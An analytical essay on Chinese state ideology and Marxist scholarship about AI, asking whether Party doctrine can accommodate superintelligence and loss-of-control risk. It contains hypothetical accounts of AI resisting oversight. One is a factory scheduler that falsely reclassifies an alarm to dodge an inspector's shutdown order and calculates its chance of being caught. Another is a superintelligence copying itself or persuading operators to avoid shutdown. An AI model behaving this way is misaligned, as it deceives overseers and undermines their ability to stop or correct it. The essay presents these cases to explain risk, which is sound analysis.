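# How Chinese state ideology frames artificial intelligence and whether it can absorb ideas of superintelligence

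## The Party's doctrine, its documents and how to weigh them

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, with Marxism-Leninism as the official state ideology throughout. Party and government overlap so heavily that writers often speak of a single Party-state. Its leaders present artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as an economic force that will raise output, modernise industry and reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology, so long as the Party leads. Superintelligence would be a machine that outperforms humans at nearly everything and might escape their control. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, most of them in Britain and the United States, developed the idea from the 1960s onwards with almost no reference to Marx.

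It is hard to tell from outside whether that idea is gaining influence in Beijing. Most of the evidence consists of texts, and Party texts follow conventions that can mislead newcomers, who may mistake a stock phrase for a revelation or miss an important change of two or three words.

### Why doctrine matters even to officials who doubt it

Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, argued in Foreign Affairs' *The World According to Xi Jinping* (2022) that ideology drives policy more often than the reverse under Xi, the Party's general secretary since 2012. Many Western observers had long ago stopped treating communism as a living belief in China. Deng Xiaoping, who opened the economy to markets from 1978, told a Party conference in 1981 to dispense with theory, and his successors seemed to follow his advice. Rudd thinks this picture is out of date, largely because shifts in Xi's doctrinal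 language came well before shifts in foreign policy. That timing would also fit a leader who makes decisions for ordinary strategic reasons and then uses theory to prepare the Party before he acts.

Whether officials believe the doctrine makes little difference to how we read their documents, because an official who believes none of it still has to argue in its terms. Howard Wang, a researcher at the American institute RAND, gives an example in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). A local official told the scholar Xueguang Zhou that however much work he described to his superiors, his report would still be bad if it left out the projects dictated from above. Someone who wants money for AI, or wants to slow AI down, likewise has to justify this in words the Party already uses, and some ideas are easier to express in those words than others.

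*Geopolitics* (2025), an article in a political science journal, goes further and treats AI in China as a means of enforcing a model of power. It bases this on a reading of two state plans, which can show how the drafters framed AI but not their motives.

### The doctrinal terms

Historical materialism is Marx's theory that the way a society produces what it needs to live shapes its institutions and ideas. The theory implies that if AI changes how people work, it will eventually change law, property and government too.

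Productive forces are labour together with the tools, materials and knowledge it uses. *Understanding New Quality Productive Forces and Accelerating Their Development* (2024), a commentary in Qiushi, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, divides them into labourers, the instruments of labour and the subjects of labour (whatever people work on), and counts data among the subjects. An AI engineer, her model and her training data easily fit these three categories. Technology has its place in the doctrine because Deng regarded it as a productive force in its own right, as The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* recounts. Marxists distinguish these forces from the relations of production, the arrangements of ownership, management and pay under which people work, and hold that the relations must change when the forces outgrow them.

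"New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is Xi's term for productive forces driven by advanced technology. He introduced it in 2023 on a tour of Heilongjiang province and defined it the following January in a speech to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (Xi, 2024) describes an innovation-led upgrade of labourers, instruments and subjects of labour together, with a large rise in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). On this definition, a steel mill qualifies if it uses AI to cut waste, but not if it only adds another furnace. Xi also restated historical materialism, calling productive forces "the final cause of all social and political changes".

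The English texts of the speech and the commentary never mention AI by name. AI already fit the categories as an instrument, but a machine with aims of its own has no obvious place in them, and neither text discusses one.

The new national system (新型举国体制) is the Party's name for concentrating state, company and university resources on chosen technologies. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, the market's role is new, because the government no longer decides alone where research money goes and firms help to shape the strategy they carry out. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, instead emphasizes command, citing the Party commission that has overseen science and technology since 2023. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must make full use of the system to become self-reliant in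 AI. English readers can easily miss the phrase because its translation varies. The state news agency Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) has "the new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide", while a Georgetown University translation of the Chinese report by Xinhua (2025) has "the new structure for leveraging national capabilities".

"Coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) is the Party's formula for pursuing growth while guarding against risks to the state and society. The April 2025 meeting followed this formula by addressing the development and supervision of AI together. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the formula can cover data leaks, riots and, in principle, an AI system that nobody can stop.

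### The terms from the AI debate

In English, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean that, or simply AI that is useful for many tasks, and translators disagree about which meaning applies in the state's plans. The Ideas Letter also argues that AI sounds man-made in Chinese but unnatural in English, because the characters in 人工 ("artificial") mean "person" and "work". The observation is interesting but weak evidence, since the English word also goes back to a Latin term for craft, and few speakers think about a word's origins when they use it.

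Superintelligence (超级智能 or 超级人工智能) is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. One possible route to it is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine good enough to design better machines would produce a successor even better at designing them, and so on. Chinese texts call this 智能爆炸, literally "intelligence explosion", or 智能爆发, which can also mean a looser "burst", such as a boom in AI products, so a text that uses the second term may not be about AI improving AI. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but Chinese texts also use the word for lesser failures. "Controllable" also has several senses.

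The basic argument for danger runs in four steps.

1. AI becomes capable enough to out-plan and outwork people in most fields.
2. Its goals differ from ours. Engineers shape a system's behaviour through training and cannot simply write the intended goal into it, so it may learn something close to that goal which comes apart from it in new situations.
3. It resists correction. This takes no malice. A system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches the system off or changes the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.
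4. A system that is both capable and beyond correction does harm on a large scale, up to human extinction.

The conclusion depends on every step. Some critics doubt that present methods lead to such capability. Others accept that step but deny that a machine must have lasting goals, or expect engineers to find and fix a bad goal while the system is still weak. The argument does not require an intelligence explosion, but such fast improvement would leave engineers less time to make that fix.

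A text has a threat-oriented framing when it describes advanced AI as a danger to human survival or human control, and not only as a tool that people may misuse. Many warnings about AI lack this framing. Forged videos, lost jobs and terrorists getting weapon designs from a chatbot are real worries, but none of them requires a machine that has its own goals and resists correction. A government can worry about all of them at length without considering the argument above.

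### Which documents carry weight

The same warning carries more weight in a speech by Xi than in a tabloid. The sources rank roughly as follows, from most to least authoritative.

| Text | Who stands behind it | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by Xi; official summaries ("readouts") of Politburo meetings | The top leader, often in front of the whole top leadership | General in wording, and few concern AI |
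| Documents of the Central Committee (the Party's several hundred most senior officials) and the State Council (the cabinet), such as five-year plans and AI Plus, the programme of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy and government | Leaders who have agreed on the text | Compromise wording |
| Ministry rules, including those of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services | One body, with legal force in its own field | Weak guide to the top leaders' views |
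| *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* | The leadership for an editorial, the author alone for many signed essays | Rank varies within a single issue |
| Academic journals | The author, within limits that editors and censors set | Influence on policy usually unknown |
| Commercial media | Reporters and companies | Permission to print is not endorsement |

The order of the top two rows is debatable. Wang gives the greatest policymaking authority to documents that leaders approve collectively. The drafters of a Party congress report, for instance, receive several thousand suggested revisions over a year. However, Party regulations under Xi now require officials to check new rules and policy documents against authoritative texts that include his speeches.

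Xi's remarks on AI are also valuable because they are rare. The newsletter ChinaTalk counted the April 2025 readout among his very few direct statements on the subject. The readout came from a "study session", a two-hour meeting at which the Politburo learns about a topic, usually from an outside expert. CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*, an annotated translation from a Washington think tank, treats such sessions as signals of what senior leaders find important, so the choice of AI as a topic suggests that it matters to them.

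In *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, editorials rank highest, then articles by an unnamed "commentator", then everything else. The first two express views that the Central Committee has approved, so they may carry more political weight than a ministry rule, even though nobody can enforce them in court. A signed essay carries less weight, even when it is by a senior figure. In 2015 Qu Qingshan, who ran the Party's history office, published an account of how Xi's "Chinese Dream" grew out of earlier slogans. Because it appeared under his own name in a Beijing city newspaper, Wang reads it as an informed opinion rather than the Party's line. Print also outranks the web. Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website ranks much lower than articles in the print journal, and a quotation "from *Qiushi*" may come from either.

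### Set phrases and pen names

A set phrase (*tifa*, 提法) is an officially fixed wording whose adoption, change or absence signals policy. Leaders argue over the wording in private. Once they settle it, officials throughout the system show support by repeating it word for word, a ritual called *biaotai* (表态, roughly "declaring where one stands"), and paraphrase counts as an error. In 1953 the Central Committee told Party committees, ministries and newspapers to replace the slogan "technology leans to one side" with wording about learning from the advanced science and technology of the Soviet Union. Small changes of this kind can reflect the outcome of power struggles, according to *Watchwords* (2012) by the China Media Project, a research group then at the University of Hong Kong.

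Wang traces in detail how the Party's formula about development and security changed. In 2002 Jiang Zemin, then general secretary, declared development the Party's top priority, and every later congress report repeated some version of the line. In 2014 Xi began trying out phrases that gave security equal weight with development. But a Central Committee communiqué of 2015 and the five-year plan that followed restated the primacy of development, and the propaganda organs didn't publicise any of Xi's variants widely. In 2020 the leadership adopted "coordinating development and security" in its collective documents. Mentions of the phrase in Chinese newspapers rose from 40 in 2019 to 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. Wang concludes that other leaders had quietly resisted for years before agreeing to the change.

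The counts leave little doubt that something changed in 2020, but they are weaker evidence of resistance before then. Xi may have been in no hurry, or the trade war and the pandemic may have prompted the change. Wang concedes that no analyst in 2014 could have identified the failure with confidence, because the gap became visible only after the phrase came into wide use. Anyone who tries to infer the leadership's view of a new subject from its reticence faces the same difficulty.

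A change in the Party's wording may also change little in practice. In 2013 the Party began describing the role of markets in allocating resources as "decisive" rather than "fundamental", and officials carefully explained the change. But Rudd writes in Foreign Affairs that the reforms stalled in 2015, and that over the next six years state-owned firms received trillions of dollars through government-backed funds.

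Counting words within one document is a poor way to weigh it. Analysts made much of the word "security" appearing 91 times in Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress, up from 54 in the 2017 report. Wang objects that they confused repetition within a single speech with the spread of a fixed phrase across many outlets, which does measure officials falling into line.

Party bodies also publish under invented names. In October 2025 *People's Daily* ran eight confident articles on the economy under the byline Zhong Caiwen. China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025) points out that no such person exists. The name stands for writing groups at the Central Propaganda Department and the Party's commission for financial and economic affairs. "Wang Xingping" stands for the CAC, so an article on AI under that byline would give the regulator's view. Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political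 Propaganda*, identified more than twenty such writing teams. Gitter and Fang (2018), in *The Chinese Communist Party’s Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, concluded that the names they investigated represent the views of the body above them.

### What public texts leave out

Most debate happens outside the open press. Wang distinguishes open publications from an internal channel (内部), where officials and scholars circulate proposals to restricted lists and are freer to disagree, and from more tightly restricted classified papers. The open press reports the result, usually without the losing arguments. If a ministry commissioned a study of loss of control over AI last year, it may well have gone into the internal channel, so its absence from the newspapers would not prove that no study was done. Classified work is even harder to access. Victor (2024), in *China’s Thickening Information Fog*, notes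 that open sources rarely give any insight into war plans, weapons systems or activities in cyberspace, areas where a state might well use advanced AI.

The share of policy documents made public is also shrinking. Victor cites a finding by the Berlin institute MERICS that Chinese ministries published 88 per cent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. The state has withheld its five-year plan on science and innovation, which would bear directly on AI. But Victor also observes that tight control helps the reader in one way, because what the censors let through stays close to the Party's preferences, so a change in it can indicate a change in policy.

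Sincerity is the hardest thing to judge. If officials have to repeat a phrase, their repeating it is little evidence that they believe it. The Party knows this. In 2018 a senior editor at *People's Daily* called on officials to oppose "false loyalty", meaning declarations of support with too little action behind them. An official who calls AI safety vital may be frightened of AI, or may just be repeating the language of the latest official readout.

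### Five degrees of uptake

The question of whether Beijing "takes superintelligence seriously" combines several things that can occur separately, so this section distinguishes five degrees of uptake of the idea. The scale is a working tool for judging the evidence on AI and is not part of Party doctrine.

1. Someone in China prints the idea.
2. Someone restates it in Party vocabulary.
3. Top leaders use it.
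4. Officials write it into rules.
5. The state changes what it funds or stops because of it.

An idea need not move through these levels in order. A ministry can put a term that no top leader has used into a technical standard. Restating an idea in Party vocabulary may also alter it. A warning about machines escaping human control could become a warning about companies escaping the Party's control, in which case the Party would have changed the idea rather than adopted it. Changes in what the state funds or prohibits are the strongest evidence of adoption because they require it to give something up. In 2013 the Central Committee approved market reforms and carefully chose a new adjective, "decisive", for the market's role, but much of the funding still ran counter to those reforms.

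## What Marxist theorists in China say a machine can be

In June 2026 the editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of *Qiushi*, invited three scholars to discuss what people will need as AI grows stronger. The lead essay, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, was by Yang Jianlei (2026), a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing. Yang never uses the word superintelligence, but he argues against the idea behind it. He writes that some people panic that machines will replace humans while others trust algorithms to solve everything, and that this confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement. He wants to dispel the myth that AI is a "quasi-subject" (类主体), something close to a mind of its own.

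Together with essays by Marxist theorists in other journals, his piece yields an argument in five steps.

1. AI is human labour and knowledge in material form.
2. It is therefore a tool of production, as a loom or a steam engine is.
3. A tool has no consciousness, values or responsibility of its own.
4. Talk of a rival mind is therefore mystification.
5. Whatever harm machines do comes from the people who use them, and above all from capital.

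The first four come from Yang Jianlei. The last comes from the second essay in the set, in which Wang Xiaowei warns against letting machines dominate people as a means of expanding capital, and wants to return machines to the control of the "associated producers" and society. If the argument that a machine cannot have aims is right, it defeats the case for danger, because such a machine could not have aims that conflict with ours.

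### Where a machine's abilities come from

Marx called labour "objectified" once a worker's effort and skill have gone into a thing that outlasts the work. A loom, for example, contains the labour of the people who built it, but it stands idle until someone's living labour sets it going. In notebooks from the late 1850s, he applied this idea to knowledge as well, describing machines as "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand".

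Lan Yang, who teaches at Renmin University's School of Marxism, builds on that passage in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Studies on Marxism* (马克思主义研究) at the end of 2025. The unofficial English translation misdates an April 2025 Politburo meeting to 2015, so its exact wording deserves some caution. Lan judges technology by how much productive power it adds and how much freedom it gives people to develop. Under private property, Lan argues, productive power grows without that freedom, because machines that could shorten the working day put people out of work instead. Lan thinks socialism can make the two grow together again.

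The concept of objectified labour is hard to fault as an account of where AI comes from. It fits a language model better than it fits a loom, since engineers train the model on text that millions of people wrote. But a machine's origin in human labour does not limit what it can do. Yang Jianlei himself says current systems recognise patterns far better than humans do. If human labour can produce a machine that surpasses its makers at one task, the concept gives no reason why human labour could not produce one that surpasses them at most tasks.

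Wang Shuixing (2021), in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, tries to set a limit. Wang, who teaches Marxism at Jiangxi Normal University, adopts a slogan that splits the Chinese term for AI in two: there is only as much intelligence (智能) as there is human work (人工). Wang argues that people supply both an AI system's purposes and its data, so its intelligence remains subordinate to theirs. This fits a system that sorts photographs using labels people have attached. It is less convincing for a system that learns by trial and error, where engineers supply a scoring rule and the system finds strategies nobody showed it.

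### What makes something a tool

Marxists treat the instruments of production as a measure of how far a society's productive forces have developed, and Yang Jianlei says AI's "ultimate" position is among those instruments. That is hard to reconcile with his statement a few paragraphs earlier that machines are evolving from passive tools into "actively collaborating agents" that perceive and decide. Lan likewise writes that AI is "no longer merely a tool of production" because it reshapes institutions and social relations, yet ends the essay by asking for a clear boundary between the human as subject and AI as tool.

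Lan and Wang Shuixing both quote Marx's remark that a cotton-spinning machine becomes capital only within certain social relations. It follows fairly directly, though neither author says so, that "tool" is a role a thing plays in somebody's work and not part of its nature. A sheepdog is an instrument of the shepherd's work on most days, but calling it an instrument doesn't explain what it does on the day it kills a lamb.

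Some orthodox statements about AI express wishes. Yang Jianlei writes that the AI humans truly hope to develop is a technical system that extends human ability and social will, not another mind. Most people who fear superintelligence hope for the same thing.

About five weeks after Yang Jianlei's essay, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"; Wen Ping, 2026) repeated his sentence about objectified labour almost word for word in a higher-ranking outlet, the print edition of *Qiushi*. Wen Ping is a pen name for commentary, so the wording probably reflects more than one professor's opinion, though the name does not reveal which office wrote the piece. The title is an exhortation, and the piece spends a long paragraph on the laws, ethics reviews and accountability rules that would keep AI a tool. This implies that AI is not a tool by nature and might not remain one without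 them.

### Consciousness, values and responsibility

The orthodox authors run these three things together, and they do not stand or fall together.

The theorists have a good case on responsibility. In January 2020 a Shenzhen court ruled that copyright protected an article generated by a Tencent program. Wang Shuixing insists that the ruling gave the program's owner a right but gave the program no standing. The same principle keeps companies liable for what their systems do, and a government worried about AI has good reason to keep it.

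Whether a machine can be conscious is harder to settle, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, but the case for danger does not depend on it. That case does assume that a system has values, but only in the sense that it ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking, as even a route planner does, and not that it makes moral judgements. The danger depends on how good the system is at reaching the outcomes it ranks highly and how many ways of reaching them are open to it.

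Marx's account of purpose supports the critics. Wang Shuixing quotes the passage in *Capital* in which the worst architect is superior to the best bee because the architect builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. Wang takes this to show that only people truly labour. But a program that generates a plan and checks it against a forecast before acting has also worked out the result beforehand, whether or not it feels anything.

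### A factory that ignores an order to stop

Suppose a ball-bearing plant uses an AI system to schedule its machines, order steel, handle maintenance alarms and write messages to staff. Engineers have trained the system to maximise the month's output. The plant makes 10,000 bearings a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month. On the tenth day an alarm sounds, and an inspector orders a five-day shutdown to examine a press.

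The system compares plans by the output it forecasts. If it complies with the shutdown order, it forecasts 250,000 bearings for the month. If it reclassifies the alarm as a sensor fault, so that the inspector withdraws the order, it forecasts 300,000. It reclassifies the alarm because that plan yields 50,000 more bearings, not because it fears the shutdown or resents the inspector.

The engineers discover the trick and add a penalty of 100,000 bearings for each time supervisors catch the system evading an order. Its behaviour now depends on the chance of being caught. At 30 per cent, evasion scores an average of 300,000 − 0.3 × 100,000 = 270,000, which still beats compliance. Compliance scores higher only when the chance is above 50 per cent. A heavier penalty lowers that threshold, but a more capable system may find ways to lower its chance of being caught. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's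 better-known example of a paperclip-making machine, which *Qiushi*'s website has used, works on the same principle.

Real systems are more complicated than this example. A model trained on thousands of tasks may not maximise any single number, and its training may also have made it defer to its operators. The plant could also install a wall switch that the software cannot access, which works as long as the software cannot mislead the person beside it. Still, the example shows that a machine can treat an order as an obstacle without being conscious or malicious.

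An orthodox Marxist would reply that people chose the target, trained the system and gave it control of the alarms. Wang Shuixing writes that intelligent tools carry the will and motives of human labour, and that people control them through prior design. On this view, the trouble at the plant is a management that puts output above safety, and under capitalism competition pushes every management in that direction. Yuan Wei writes more generally, in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？*, that the benefits and risks of AI both come from its application, which depends on the mode of production.

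Chinese academics have also found support for this view abroad. A doctoral student at a Chinese school of Marxism translated *人工智能的隐晦政治* (Cugurullo, 2026), a Marxist critique by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo calls uncontrollable AI a myth. He thinks humanity has not lost control of AI, and that the problem is the few powerful people who control it.

Much of this reply is right. An accident investigator would first ask who gave the system access to the alarms, and competition does tempt firms to cut corners. But settling who is to blame does not stop the press. Changing the owner would not help with that either, since the same system would produce the same plan for a state plant with a production quota. Public ownership might still help by easing the pressure to install such a system before anyone has tested it. "Prior design" also fits a programmed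 machine better than a trained one, because engineers find out what a trained system has learned only after training it.

Lan offers a different reassurance, that AI cannot truly understand "existence" or "needs" and that humanity is fully capable of leading its development. The first claim does not support the second, because a powerful system that doesn't understand what people need would be worse to leave in charge of a factory than one that does.

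Cugurullo's remedy is also a poor fit for China. He wants citizens to steer AI through public politics, or to stop its development from the outset, and his complaint about undemocratic control by a few applies to governments too. Lan mentions public participation but relies mainly on the socialist state, which is supposed to harness capital and prevent its "disorderly expansion". Lan thus turns a warning about machines that escape human control into a reason for the Party-state to supervise companies.

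### Who creates value when nobody works

Wang Shuixing also has a theoretical reason for resisting the idea of a machine that can do everything. He writes that to accept that AI could completely replace human labour is to reject Marx's labour theory of value and with it the foundations of Marxism. The consequences for Marxism don't help predict what engineers will build, but there is a real puzzle behind his worry, and Chinese Marxists disagree about it.

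According to the theory, the value of a commodity depends on the labour time that society needs to produce it. Machines create no new value but pass on the value they already contain as they wear out. Workers create new value, and more of it than they receive in wages. The difference, surplus value, is the source of profit, and Marx called its capture exploitation. The value of output is c + v + s, where c is the value of the machines and materials used up, v is wages and s is surplus value, all measured in hours of labour.

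These invented figures for 1,000 chairs show what automation does to each part, on the assumption that chairs sell at their value.

| | c | v | s | Total value | Rate of profit, s/(c + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories full of workers | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Mostly automated factories | 1,300 | 50 | 50 | 1,400 | 4% |
| Factories without workers, using machines that people build | 1,350 | 0 | 0 | 1,350 | 0% |
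| No human labour at any stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The first firm to automate still sells its 1,000 chairs for 2,000 hours, as its rivals do, but they cost it only 1,350, so its surplus rises from 500 hours to 650. Once its rivals automate too, the price falls to 1,400 hours and the surplus shrinks to 50. Wang quotes Marx's statement of this law, that once machines have spread through an industry, surplus value comes only from the workers whom capitalists still employ to run them.

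In the bottom row, the factories make as many chairs as before, but the chairs have no value in Marx's sense. Nobody earns a wage, so nobody is exploited by his definition, but the owners of the machines still own all the chairs.

Wang argues that this will not happen. He says no factory is truly unmanned, because engineers still work in the control centre and research department behind an empty shop floor. But this describes factories as they are now, and he gives no reason why the number of engineers cannot keep falling. He also argues that too few people could buy the products, since AI systems do not buy goods, unemployed workers have no money, and the owners cannot consume everything themselves. This argument is stronger, but it implies that automation would lead to a crisis, not that firms would hold back from it. The firm that automates first gains 150 hours whatever later happens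 to the market as a whole, and Marxists in particular should expect it to go ahead.

Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论*, argues that under private ownership AI pushes workers into unemployment and then into a "useless class". Wang calls the useless class a false problem, because automation makes only those who live off the work of others superfluous. Both teach Marxism at provincial universities and published in the same year, so the question of whether AI can make workers permanently redundant was evidently still open in doctrine. Both propose social ownership of the machines as the remedy.

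Marx may already have dealt with the case in the bottom row of the table. Wang quotes a passage from Marx's notebooks in which production based on exchange value breaks down, and everyone gains the time and means for art and science. On this reading, full automation would end the kind of society that the labour theory of value describes without refuting the theory, so Wang's alarm on its behalf would be unnecessary. He partly accepts this, since he expects AI may eventually take over all the work people do merely to survive.

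His conclusion plays on Marx's line that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. He predicts that the "intelligent mill" will give socialism and communism, but only if people carry out a social revolution as well as a technical one. Wang Shuixing (2022), in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”*, says more bluntly that AI will put an end to the capitalist class, not to humanity. Feng Xiang, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that AI could at last make a planned economy work.

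The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that economic planners cannot gather the scattered knowledge that market prices carry. Better computers deal with part of this problem, but they do not make factory managers report honestly or settle what people ought to want. A system able to plan a national economy would also be the bearings scheduler on a vast scale, with every ministry depending on it. Anyone who hopes AI will bring about communism therefore has more reason than most to ask how to switch such a system off, but Wang does not raise the question.

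Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject the labour theory of value, but even if it is correct, it cannot be used to determine what machines can do. "AI creates no value" describes how a society accounts for labour. Something that creates no value in this sense can still do serious harm, as a river does when it floods a village.

### Alienation and sudden leaps

Wang Shuixing allows at one point that a machine able to fully replace human labour might well develop an anti-human "consciousness", and he wonders whether people would dare to use it. He offers this as a reason why producers would not want such machines. A year later he dismissed talk of a "singularity" or the end of humanity as contrary to fact.

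Marxism has better resources for the subject than this aside, most obviously the concept of alienation, in which something people make comes to dominate them. Lan cites Marx and Engels on a human product that gains power over its makers, "eluding our control, thwarting our expectations", and ruins their plans. The passage, from *The German Ideology*, is about the division of labour, but Lan applies it to technology. A Party theorist who wanted to write about loss of control could cite it as a highly respectable source.

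Lan uses it to argue against private property. In Lan's account, technology escapes its makers because capital directs it, so socialism is the cure and there is no need for "excessive worry". Liu similarly argues that machines serving profit leave people enslaved by things. *审思与扬弃* (2026), an article on AI and human powers, warns against confusing alienation with objectification, the ordinary process of putting human abilities into things. It treats AI as objectification and describes it as a confirmation of human powers.

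Wen Ping is more anxious. The commentary says that machines should not become alienated into a force that dominates humans, and that such concerns are by no means like those of the man in the Chinese proverb who feared the sky would fall. The danger it describes could arise without any machine rebelling, if AI decides how to distribute information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question the decisions.

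Alienation also causes a problem for the orthodox argument, and these authors do not discuss it. Marxists have always held that capital, which has no consciousness, drives owners and workers alike towards an accumulation that none of them decided on. Someone who believes this cannot also believe that only a conscious being could come to dominate people. An orthodox author might answer that capital acts through human beings, who can abolish it by changing their relations with one another. That answer has some force, but it also limits alienation to social arrangements that people could end together. A theorist would have to go outside Marxism for the idea of a product that predicts and prevents people's attempts to end its domination.

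The other resource is the dialectical law that gradual changes in quantity turn into changes of quality. Engels's stock example was water, which gets hotter degree by degree and then boils. Yang Jianlei applies the law to the move from AI that classifies things to AI that generates them, and Lan calls general AI a "revolutionary leap" in technology. Both still treat AI after the leap as a tool, though the law doesn't require this. A Marxist could easily argue that a long series of better tools ends in something that is no longer a tool. China's AI safety rules already contain a scenario of a sudden leap in intelligence.

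But the law is too permissive to count as evidence for superintelligence. The law holds that leaps occur, but doesn't specify when they happen or what they produce. Finding that out requires studying AI systems. The law removes an objection in principle to superintelligence but leaves open whether anyone will build it.

A theorist can also mention loss of control without revising the theory. *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, a 2025 article by Li Shenglong in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, warns of "technology spinning out of control and backfiring on humanity" (unofficial translation). Li is a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He does not explain how the backfiring would happen, and the surrounding paragraphs discuss biased algorithms, privacy and unclear liability, so he may have meant lesser failures. His remedies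 include monitoring, emergency plans and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

### Scholars who reject the tool view

Other Chinese academics have said for years that AI might become more than a tool. Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, wrote in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) that further progress could produce a superintelligence that surpasses people in every intellectual respect and might dominate, enslave or even destroy them. He was hopeful on the whole, because he expected human intellect to keep developing too. After the release of ChatGPT, Wang Xingfu, of Fudan University's centre for the study of foreign Marxism, asked in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (2023) whether an AI with humanlike consciousness, but without the body's limits on memory and stamina, would displace humanity from its dominant position.

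The most developed challenge appeared in November 2025 in *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学), a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) disputes the common picture of narrow AI, general intelligence and superintelligence as stages on one smooth path. He compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it, and he describes three breaks. The first is technological and separates the tool from the autonomous agent. The second is philosophical and comes when superintelligent systems become subjects of knowledge, able to know things in their own right. The third is ontological, concerning what kinds of being exist, and involves superintelligence appearing as "a novel Other" that changes the terms of human existence.

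His best point against the orthodox view, though a modest one, is that people who call AI an auxiliary tool are saying what it ought to be, not what it is (*人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, 2025). This applies to Yang Jianlei's sentence about the AI that humans truly hope to develop. He also argues that machines that learn directly from the physical world would gain experience that doesn't come from humans, which would break the link between human work and machine intelligence that Wang Shuixing asserts in the slogan.

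His evidence that machines are already becoming subjects is weaker. He cites RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot-control model that could work out which object to pick up as an improvised hammer, and sees a certain degree of subjecthood in this. Choosing the object does show simple planning, but it is very little evidence of consciousness.

In Yang Qingfeng's version of the shutdown problem, people can throw away a broken tool without owing it an explanation, but a superintelligence might respond to an order to shut down. It might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or persuade its operators to change their minds. Copying and persuasion are close to what the bearings scheduler would do, but Yang derives them from the system's standing as an agent, not from a forecast of output. He thinks the best outcome would be a system that takes humanity as its highest end and switches itself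 off, much as a person might sacrifice their own life.

He then borrows the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's idea of a leap of faith and suggests that unconditional trust, like Abraham's trust in God, may be all that people can offer a superintelligence. Few safety engineers would agree, and the recommendation is alarming if the system might copy itself to avoid shutdown. He adds that the article is philosophical speculation about a possible future, not an attempt to prove that general intelligence or superintelligence is possible.

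Part of his framework comes from Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences known abroad for his political theory of "all under heaven" (天下). In Yang Qingfeng's account, Zhao holds that superintelligence would bring about an "upgrade of being" (存在的升级). Some inventions, he argues, revolutionize the way people exist by opening up a new kind of life and defining a new possible world. Zhao also argues that the development of AI is ultimately a political problem, because any limits on it would need worldwide cooperation. Yang Qingfeng finds "upgrade" too mild for superintelligence because it suggests continuity, and he prefers a "leap of being" (存在的飞跃).

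Xiang Jiuyu (2026), in *走向人机共生的精神文明新形态*, comes closest to putting such fears into Party language. Xiang, of Wuhan University, foresees a new form of "spiritual civilisation", a long-standing Party term for culture and morals, in which humans and machines live in symbiosis. Though optimistic overall, he warns of "sovereignty reversal" (主权反转), a potential singularity at which the evolution of machines comes to dominate human development. It would come about through people's growing dependence on machines, algorithms that control what they read, and machines that intervene in how they think. His account of machine dominance leaves out machines that resist correction. He proposes the familiar remedy of human-centred values and better governance.

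All this writing passed the censors, and the Academy's website reposted Yang Qingfeng's article in January 2026. Chinese scholars can therefore say in a leading state journal that a machine might become a subject and even threaten human survival. This does not show that any leader agrees with them. These are signed works, and Yang Qingfeng presents the article as speculation and does not call for a halt to research. The orthodox essays are not rulings either, and the editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts* offered theirs "for readers' reference". The commentary in which Wen Ping insists that AI is a tool is more likely to represent an institution's view.

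State funding is no more reliable as a sign that a paper follows the official line. Sun Kaiqi (2026) calls for an ethics that treats humans and AI as two subjects in balance, which directly contradicts *Qiushi*. Yet the article acknowledges a Ministry of Education grant, awarded for a project that studies students' "poverty of meaning" from the perspective of Xi Jinping Thought on Culture. The ministry presumably meant to fund research on students, not a theory of machine subjects.

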